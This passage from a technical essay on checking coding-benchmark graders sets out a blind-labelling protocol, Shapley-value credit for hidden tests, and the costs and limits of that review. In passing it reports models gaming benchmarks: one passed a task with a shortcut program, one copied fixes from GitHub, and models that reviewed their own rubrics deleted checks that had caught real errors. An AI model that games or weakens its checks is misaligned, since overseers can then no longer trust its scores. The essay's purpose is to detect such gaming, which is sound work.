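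A method with no errors in 29 cases could still have a true error rate of nearly 10%, so the contrast is weaker than it first appears. A larger study in the same review tested nine ways of checking patches on 1,988 patches from a different repair tool, and the methods that relied on similarity or learned patterns did worse on these new patches. Hidden tests run the code, so their results should depend less on its style. But a test that imports `get_annotation` still rejects some solutions because of how their code is organised.

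New models can also find shortcuts that no earlier submission used. Examples are the 134-line program that passed ReviveBench's fluid-flow task and the model that copied fixes from GitHub. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* mentions an older weakness in an experiment on repairing PHP, where the patched interpreter was also used to judge its own tests, so a patch could in principle have affected its own grade. If no reviewed submission exploits such a weakness, it does not show up in the agreement figure.

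The remedy is to label some of the new model's own submissions before relying on its score. This is more urgent when the score jumps suddenly or the model fails tasks that weaker models pass. Identical failures by several models can point to a faulty test, so failing submissions are worth comparing whenever a new model is added to the benchmark. Liu and colleagues found the timing error in their reference program only because three models had produced identical logs.

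### A protocol against hidden errors

The following protocol extends the stopping rule given earlier. It assumes a benchmark with hidden tests for each task.

1. Set aside the held-out sample before the first round. It should have two parts, reported separately: fresh submissions to tasks that the loop will revise, and submissions to tasks that the loop will leave alone. Designers open it once, after the last revision.
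2. In every round, draw submissions at random from the grader's passes and from its failures. Include some on which the reviewers and the grader already agree.
3. Have reviewers label each submission before they see the grader's verdict, the test results or any earlier label. Mix some old submissions into each new batch.
4. Record every change to a test, description, label or list of tasks, with the reason and the sentence in the task description that supports it. Keep dropped tasks in the record and publish both agreement figures.
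5. For each new model, label 30 random passes and 30 random failures before publishing its score.

The held-out sample needs both new submissions to the revised tasks and tasks that nobody has examined, because each task has its own tests. The new submissions show whether the repairs work on code that the designers had not seen, but not whether the tests work in the unexamined tasks, which may be most of the benchmark. The sample also has to stay out of training data. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published benchmarks and adding canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that let developers find and remove a document from their training data.

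The record should keep the result of every test, along with the version details recommended earlier. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an audit in which correcting the software that reads test logs changed the verdicts on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified, without any change to the tests.

#### Checking a test before deleting it

A simple calculation by Asgari and colleagues can show what would be lost by deleting a test. They devised it for rubrics in which an answer must meet every item, but it also applies to hidden tests, since a submission must pass them all. If a submission fails *k* tests, each of those tests gets 1/*k* of the responsibility. This share is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among members of a group. The sum of a test's shares over the wrong submissions is its credit for catching errors, and the sum over the correct ones is its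 blame for false rejections.

If three tests fail a wrong submission, each gets a third of a point of credit, and the designers could delete any one of them without letting the submission through. If only one test fails it, that test gets the full point, and deleting it would let the submission through. The calculation uses only the individual test results and one pass/fail label per submission, so it requires no extra review.

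In the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, models that reviewed their rubrics deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught an error that no other check caught, and only 2 had contributed to a false rejection. The researchers then tried a set of rules that blocked harmful edits and protected checks learned from human labels. On cloud systems not used to set the rules, 9 of 10 rubrics that would otherwise have drifted stayed within 5 points of their starting quality.

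#### What it costs

The main expense is reviewers' time. The final check in the stopping rule needs 186 labelled submissions per model. Each submission gets two reviewers, and about one in ten gets a third, for a total of roughly 390 reviews. At half an hour per review, the check takes almost 200 hours per model, and more if wrong submissions are hard to find. Rechecking a new model with 60 submissions takes about 63 hours on the same assumptions. Computing is cheap by comparison. Han and Kim collected 129,770 verdicts from AI judges, and their main evaluation cost $237.

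There are other drawbacks. Designers can't repair the faults they suspect in held-out tasks until after the final check. Blind labelling is slow, so a developer who wants to announce a new model's score may have to wait a week or two for the labels.

#### What it still misses

Labeling 30 passes and 30 failures is enough to reveal a large change. The new model's false rejection rate rises from 3.4% to 13.2%. If it truly solves 70% of the tasks and the grader accepts 5% of its wrong submissions, reviewers would find about 7 correct submissions among the 30 failures, compared with about 2 at the old rate. Small changes would go unnoticed. Even if all 30 passes are correct, the true share of wrong passes could be as high as 10%. A shortcut that accounts for 1% of passes has a 74% chance of not appearing among the 30.

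Random checks and blind labels also fail if everyone misreads a task in the same way. A reviewer who tries only text passwords will accept the faulty Django patches whether or not they can see the test results. Running the project's full test suite or working out an unusual case by hand is more likely to find such mistakes, but only if someone thinks of the right case.

More reviewing also cannot settle a question that the task leaves open. The researchers who could not decide on 51 of 77 patches had the issue, the code, the reference solution and a test that showed exactly where each patch differed from it. Another reviewer might have given a confident verdict on some of them, but it would still be unclear from the issue which behaviour its author wanted.
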